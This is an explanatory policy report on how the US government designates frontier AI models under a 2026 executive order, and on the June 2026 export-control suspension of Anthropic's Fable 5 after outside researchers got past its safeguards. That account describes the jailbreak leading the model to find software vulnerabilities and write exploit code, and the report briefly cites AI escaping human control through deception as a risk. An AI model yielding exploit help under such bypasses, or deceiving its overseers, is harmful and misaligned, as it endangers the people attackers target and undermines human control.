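# Government designation of frontier-class AI models through national-security testing

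## What does it mean for a government to designate a model as frontier-class?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. Governments have begun to single out such models because some of them have abilities that affect national security, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. A government designates a model by officially deciding that it belongs to a defined class, and any consequences of belonging to that class then apply. President Donald Trump created the main American class, "covered frontier model", when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable class, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

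"Frontier-class" is a descriptive phrase for the models a government designates in this way, and it has no legal standing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not use the phrase, and no other official text appears to.

### Why the frontier moves

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, counted seven frontier models in mid-May 2026. Five came from American companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.3. The others were France's Mistral Large 3 and China's DeepSeek V4. Such lists go out of date quickly. By June OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for release, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The models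 on general sale are also evidently not the same set as those that worry a security agency. The memo's list left out Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had alarmed Washington a month before the memo, presumably because the public could not use it.

Because the frontier moves, some definitions compare models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, counts any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model therefore drops out of the Forum's class automatically once another model at least as good has been in wide use for a year. With a fixed threshold, the class grows as the technology improves, because new models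 qualify and old ones never drop out.

It is unclear which of these suits national security, because being among the most advanced models is only a rough sign of being a risky one. A model that could help someone break into a power grid in 2026 will still have that ability in 2028, when it is far behind the frontier, though by then defenders may have repaired the flaws it would find. A model can also be dangerous without ever having been at the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that some systems may have dangerous abilities in one area while scoring poorly on general tests.

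Lawmakers must also write the definition into law. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that too broad a definition subjects fairly harmless models to needless regulation, while too narrow a definition lets risky ones escape it. Correcting a bad definition takes time. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites American agencies' estimates that issuing a rule takes between six months and more than four years, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration, although a minor change to a definition might go faster. These delays are an argument for letting an official decide model by model, because a list of leading models goes out of date within weeks.

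### A label, a test, a licence and a certificate

News coverage of these schemes often confuses tests, labels, licences and safety certificates. A test measures how well a model does on a set of tasks. A label is an official's decision, usually based on such measurements, about which class the model belongs to. A licence is permission that a company must have before it may release the model. A safety certificate is a statement that a product meets some safety standard, like those that aviation authorities issue for aircraft designs.

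A government can test a model without deciding whether it may be released. According to the news pages of NIST, the federal standards institute, American government testers evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tests informed officials and the public about the models, but the government could not permit or refuse their release because they were already out.

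Executive Order 14409 creates a label for frontier models, and one clause provides that nothing in its section on those models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The government may not have kept to that in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation holds that interventions in June 2026 created a licensing scheme in all but name, and Conner (2026) describes the system the same way in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

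A model earns the label by being unusually capable at cyber operations, so the label is more like a hazard class on a chemical drum than a certificate of safety. An unlabelled model isn't necessarily safe either. It may have fallen short of the cyber threshold and still be useful to someone making a chemical weapon, or its developer may never have submitted it for testing. President Joe Biden's earlier order also focused on a model's underlying abilities, and explicitly stated that a model could meet its definition of a dangerous class even if the developer had added protections against misuse.

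### From definition to removal

Any designation scheme has to settle six matters in order: the definition of the class, the evidence that a model fits it, the decision-maker, the decision, its consequences, and a way to remove the designation. Schemes differ mostly in which of these they specify.

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large and broadly applicable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Because this definition is hard to apply to an actual model, the order also set a temporary threshold. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the reporting duties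 would apply to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a LawAI paper from before the order's revocation, explains that this gave companies simple criteria they could check for themselves. Developers calculated whether they had to report, and no official had to rule on any particular model, so the order created a class without designation in the strict sense.

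A general-purpose model can qualify under the EU's AI Act in two ways. It is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate it by decision. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it weighs criteria such as the model's size and number of users.

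Under the Trump order, the Director of the National Security Agency designates models on the basis of classified tests, and designation leads to early access for the government and selected "trusted partners". Outsiders cannot see what definition applies. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), told Congress in July that the order does not define "covered frontier model". Officials had until August to settle the details, and CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported in September that the White House had finalised its testing framework without releasing it. The order also contains no procedure for removing the label from a model that newer ones have overtaken, or for a developer to challenge the testers' findings.

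The evidence step brings in four technical terms:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare one model with another.
- A threshold is the level, of test performance or of some other measure, at which a model enters the class. AI companies set thresholds of their own that trigger extra precautions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that further testing would show a new model had crossed one.
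- Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. With weak elicitation, a low score may reflect the testers more than the model.
- Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, such as trained refusals and filters on its answers.

Safeguards complicate testing because a model that refuses a task can look like one that cannot do it. To address this, agreements made in May 2026 allow developers to give American testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

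### The American bodies

The Commerce Department does much of the government's published testing, but an intelligence agency has the power to designate models. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

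The centre recently gained another name. In September 2026 the White House began a campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026), and the centre's own web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's news pages use both names, and most of the work so far appears under CAISI. On the centre's page, "SI" covers commercial AI systems in general, so the new wording does not denote a more powerful class of model. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

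CAISI chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to reach experts a standards institute does not have on staff, such as nuclear weapons designers and intelligence officers. NIST announced it in November 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Its remit includes radiological and nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

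Two of the participants have a larger role under the 2026 order. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of services such as hospitals and utilities defend their own.

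The Energy Department contributes its national laboratories, whose history its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) traces back to the Manhattan Project. Ten of the 17 joined TRAINS at the start. Testing needs people who can judge whether a model's answer to a question about weapons is correct, and few people outside such laboratories can. Most of the laboratories are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which a university, non-profit or company runs under long-term contract to a government sponsor. Commerce has no FFRDC for AI. The Federation of American Scientists proposes creating one in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, arguing that the form combines the flexibility of a private organisation with the mission of a public agency.

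### From the Biden order to May 2026

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Biden's 2023 executive order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results. The agreements also did not cover the other leading developers.

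Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name and giving it the new task of guarding against what the Department of Commerce called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The institute continued to test models and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

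The administration changed course because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026 but withheld it from general release over safety concerns. The company said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Weeks before the preview, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and in effect blacklisted it. Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was now drafting guidance to let agencies use the company's new models despite that ban. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, so officials could not treat the issue as specific to one company.

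On 4 May, reports said the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to get first access to models but not the power to block their release. The next day, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department disclosed that it had renegotiated the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the administration's priorities. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. CAISI had also just changed directors. Chris Fall had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days in the job.

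An executive order was to follow within the month, but Trump postponed the signing. The text he signed on 2 June set the period of early government access at 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

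## How does designation work under Executive Order 14409?

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers designation, and most of the rest of the order directs agencies to strengthen cyber defences. As printed in the Federal Register, Section 3 has three subsections: (a) creates a classified test and a threshold, (b) creates a voluntary framework through which developers can bring models to the government, and (c) disclaims any licensing power. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to carry out (a) and (b).

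### Who builds the test and who decides

The Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Director of CISA) must develop the "classified benchmarking process." They must consult the White House Chief of Staff (acting through the National Cyber Director), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Secretary of Commerce (acting through the Director of NIST). Treasury is an odd choice to lead a test of hacking ability, and the order gives no reason for it. Treasury also leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that Section 2 creates. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, suggested that its role in the clearinghouse might reflect the influence of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had done much to shape White House AI policy since Mythos.

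The process measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The officials must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Because they must "maintain" the process as well as develop it, they can presumably change the threshold later, but the order sets no schedule for reviewing it.

The next sentence states that "[s]uch a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. Treasury and Commerce are no longer on the list. NIST, the parent of CAISI, therefore has a say in the design of the test but is not guaranteed one in the result.

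It is unclear which determination the sentence means. The preceding sentence directs officials to "determine" only the threshold. Read literally, then, the NSA Director sets the threshold, and the order leaves open who applies it to a particular model. But "such a determination" suggests more than one determination, and subsection (b) uses the same verb for individual models, where developers engage "the Federal Government" to determine whether a model qualifies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the sentence as giving the NSA Director authority over whether a given model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as covering both setting the threshold and applying it to models, and objects to the same official doing both.

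The broader reading seems more likely, because it would be strange for the order to name who sets the threshold but not who designates individual models. But the text does not settle the question. Under the narrow reading, the framework could let CAISI or a committee designate individual models without contradicting the order.

Developers may not learn much about either decision. Officials are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the officials decide what to share. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold. The criteria also will not go through notice and comment, the usual procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and the public responds.

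### What the framework lets developers do

Subsection (b) lists three things developers "would be able to" do. They can work with the government to find out whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. They can also help the government select the "trusted partners" that will get early access. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

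The subsection's 30-day limit applies to government access to models that are already covered, and there is no limit on how long the government may take to decide whether a model is covered. The text also does not specify what the government will do with a model during the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service reasonably infers that the aim is to probe it for offensive and defensive cyber uses. The order does not require a report at the end of the period or set any consequence for a bad result.

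The government may also want to use the models it reviews. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The framework's rules on "use" would have to specify whether officials may use a model in their work during the review or only test it. The Congressional Research Service also warns that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and that federal systems holding such details could become a target for attackers.

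### Thirty days before what?

The government has access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government also counts as a trusted partner. The government gets access first, followed by the other partners and then the public. The text doesn't specify how long the partners' stage lasts.

News reports often describe the period differently. An Associated Press story that Fortune (2026) carried on the day of the signing said the government would vet systems for up to a month before their public release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* described the government and the partners as having access during the same 30 days before publication. The Congressional Research Service's explainer has the wording right. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed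 in a lawsuit over the framework, also puts the government first, but describes the government's access as "exclusive" and as coming before that of any other entity. The order does not guarantee that. For example, an outside testing firm that is not a trusted partner could have the model at the same time without contradicting the text.

The difference affects how long a model stays off the market. If a developer gives the government the full 30 days and then gives partners another 30, the public waits 60 days. If the 30 days ended at public release, the government and partner stages could run at the same time. However, the order sets only a maximum of "up to 30 days", counted back from a date the developer plans, so a company could offer a week and still comply.

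### The draft with 90 days

Trump originally planned to sign the order on 21 May. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, had called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk had also spoken to the president. Trump himself said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared for the country's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

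Politico obtained and published the seven-page draft. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, quoted much of the draft's Section 3, under which developers could give the government access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners. Apart from the 90-day figure, the quoted passages match the signed order almost word for word. The draft already included the classified benchmarks and made the NSA Director the decision-maker. Sacks feared licensing even though the draft explicitly disclaimed it, and Trump signed the same disclaimer 12 days later with a shorter review period.

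Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The shorter period reduces the load on reviewers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models in hand at any time if reviews lasted the full 90 days, and about two if they lasted 30. Taking part could still delay releases, depending on how finished a model has to be when the government receives it.

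### What the disclaimer covers

The disclaimer in subsection (c) covers developing, publishing and releasing new models, but it only governs how Section 3 is interpreted. An official cannot cite Section 3 as authority to require a licence, but the government can still restrict a model under another law, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

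Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not win in court by pointing to the disclaimer alone. The disclaimer may have been a minor concession anyway. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up licensing without a statute authorizing it, and the order does not invoke one.

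Submitting a model is voluntary, but being assessed and labelled may not be. Just Security notes that the order uses the word "voluntary" twice, once for the clearinghouse and once for the framework. The word does not appear in subsection (a), which covers the benchmarks and the designation. Christopher Koopman, the Abundance Institute's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers can decline the program but not the label.

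How much this matters depends on whether the NSA can test a model without the developer's help. Once a model is on sale, the agency can presumably use it as any customer would, although the model's safeguards may hide some of its capabilities. Before release, the NSA generally needs the developer to provide the model, through the framework or an agreement with CAISI. A developer is therefore most likely to receive an unwanted designation after its model is public, when it is too late for early access.

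Section 2 directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Its examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Such a label might still steer these customers towards a model, but the order places no duty on a developer that stays out of the framework.

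### The framework finished in August

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, White House staff went through the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini called the text a "current draft" and found it unclear whether it was final, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement.

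Most public information about the framework's contents is second-hand, from people who described the meetings anonymously to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Closed-source here means that the developer does not release the model's trained parameters. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It excludes open models and explicitly provides that nothing in it restricts them after release.

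The framework's definition differs from the order's. The order has a single test, whether a model's cyber capability exceeds a classified threshold, and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The framework's "national security risks" could include much more than hacking, and what counts as "state-of-the-art" changes as models improve, unlike a fixed threshold. People outside the process can't tell whether the classified threshold gives the framework's vague terms their precise meaning or whether a model has to meet the framework's conditions and the threshold separately.

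Under the reported rules, models would stay in high-security environments during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who had access to them. Access by "employees" would also be limited, though it is unclear whether this means the developer's staff or the government's. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office or agency in charge. This fits the narrow reading of the order, in which the NSA Director sets the threshold and others may apply it, but it is equally consistent with a group doing the review and the Director making the final decision.

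Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This helps testing, because an early version may lack abilities that later training adds. But a company that submits an almost finished model has little work left to do while it waits, so the 30 days are more likely to delay the release. The order also allows for an earlier start, inviting developers to ask about models "under development".

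Other parts of the framework have not leaked. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could be among them. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

The White House has no plans to publish the text, although only the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The official who announced the framework said that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. The order does not require publication either. Several groups have since asked for the text or the rules behind it:

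- In an August U.S. Senate (2026) letter, senators requested an unclassified account, within 30 days, of the standards for restricting a model and the legal authority for doing so.
- On 1 September Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, and it is not asking for the classified threshold. It sought a preliminary injunction the same day, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).
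- On 9 September more than two dozen organisations of the left and right published a letter calling for release, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led with the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions.

The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed which models it covers among the open questions. There has been no known official release since.

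### One model, step by step

Suppose a fictional American company, Larkfield, has almost finished Heron, a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. Larkfield plans to release Heron to trusted partners on 1 April 2027 and to the public on 1 May. In the table below, "known" means the order's text supports the point, "reported" means the point comes from press accounts, and "unknown" means no public source settles it.

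| Step | What happens to Heron | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Larkfield chooses to ask the government whether Heron is covered. | Known |
| Version | Officials encourage Larkfield to submit a version close to the one it will sell. | Reported |
| Eligibility | Heron qualifies for review because it is closed. An open-weight Heron would leave the procedure here. | Reported |
| Test | The government measures Heron's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks. | Known |
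| Threshold | Heron needs a certain result to count as covered. | Unknown: the level, the tasks and how long the assessment takes |
| Decision | The NSA Director consults other officials and designates Heron. | Known if "such a determination" includes single models; otherwise unknown |
| Notice | Larkfield learns the result and the reasons for it. | Unknown: officials share assessments "as appropriate" |
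| Access | Larkfield can give the government access from 2 March, 30 days before the partners' date. | Known |
| Handling | The government's copy sits in secure storage, and logs record who uses it. | Reported |
| Review | Officials from several offices examine Heron. | Reported; what happens after a bad result is unknown |
| Partners | Larkfield and the government select partners together, and the partners get Heron on 1 April. | Known; the selection criteria are unknown |
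| Public release | Larkfield releases Heron on 1 May. Section 3 does not authorise a licence requirement. | Known; whether officials would ask Larkfield to wait is unknown |

If the 30 days ended at public release, as many news reports say, the government could receive Heron as late as 1 April, the same day as the partners, and still have its full 30 days.

Larkfield could also choose not to take part, and Heron would then go on sale on 1 May without any review under the framework. The NSA could open an account that afternoon and run its benchmarks. On the broader reading of the order, it could then designate the model, and nobody would be required to tell Larkfield.

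## What did the first government interventions in 2026 show?

The government intervened in two frontier model releases in June 2026, while officials were still writing the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

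### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

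According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations joined Anthropic's staff before the launch in trying to break the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A source close to the company also said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and that the government had not objected. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and the lack of an objection does not show that the government approved the launch.

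Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the night of Thursday 11 June about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

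In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account.

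The order let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export control to get the model withdrawn. That is plausible, since they had spent the day asking for its withdrawal.

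### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what an ordinary defender would ask.

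The administration saw it differently. Former AI czar David Sacks wrote in a post that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the jailbreak gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, a claim Anthropic denies.

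In *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor objected to Anthropic's comparison because a weaker model may spot a flaw when shown the right snippet of code, yet be unable to search a whole codebase by itself with few false alarms. If so, the comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not how much else the same bypass could have reached. The contributor added that Fable was supposed to refuse even harmless-looking cyber questions, so any successful bypass meant the safeguards had failed.

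Anthropic says it deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests. This "safety margin" means that a minor jailbreak usually unlocks something that was safe anyway. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how dangerous the demonstrated flaws were, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

The government's assessment is hard to reconstruct. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already held that view on 12 June, it would not seem to support an emergency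 ban, but CAISI may have formed the view only afterwards.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, having determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). These partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter exempted them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement, but did not mention any exemption for Fable 5.

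The version with fewer safeguards was made available again first. This makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about how reliably it refused requests. Limiting access to a short list of known users is a protection. Fable was sold to anyone, so it had to rely on its filters.

Four days later Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

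Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. The company also offered computing power for the government's tests and staff to work alongside its evaluators. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the offer of safeguards for testing goes beyond what the June order describes. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which additional partners could have Mythos 5.

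### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on its next release since before the Fable shutdown. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* gives a blunter account, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval.

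Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, requested the limited release. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly supported this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyber capability, while producing about a third as much output. But OpenAI rated Sol below "Critical", its top level of cyber risk, because in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers the model found bugs and parts of exploits without completing a full attack on its own.

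OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to roughly 20 partners (Quartz, 2026). It is unclear how much say the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean simply that it sent over the names. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would amount to a veto. Altman also wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (quoted in teiss, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*), which fits a veto better than just sending over the names.

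The preview also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI says Terra performs comparably to GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. Officials may have asked OpenAI to delay the whole family, or OpenAI may have preferred to launch the models together.

CAISI carried out more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the green light. OpenAI announced the launch late that night and released all three models on Thursday 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that a White House official rejected this description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. That may be legally correct, since no public legal order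 bound OpenAI, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported warning, which came 12 days after he had threatened Anthropic with prosecution.

### Why export control is a different power

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, whether or not anyone has designated it. They have a different legal basis from designation and very different consequences for a developer that refuses to cooperate.

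| | Designation | Export control, as used on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Executive Order 14409 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and Commerce regulations |
| Who decides | The NSA Director, after consulting other officials | The Commerce Department |
| Ground | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | National-security risk from foreign access |
| Effect | A label, and a voluntary route to early government access | A licence requirement for access by foreign nationals |
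| Penalty for refusing | None in the order | Civil and criminal penalties |

The two sides were arguing in June about whether Fable 5's safeguards held. A designation would not have addressed that question, because the order's test measures capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so both would presumably fall on the same side of any threshold if testers removed the safeguards.

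Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letters take effect without a published rule or public comment. Kessler told Congress that they do not need sign-off from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and that this one had no interagency review.

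Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm finds a factual basis for concern about those services but knows of no precedent for using that concern to control access by every foreign person worldwide.

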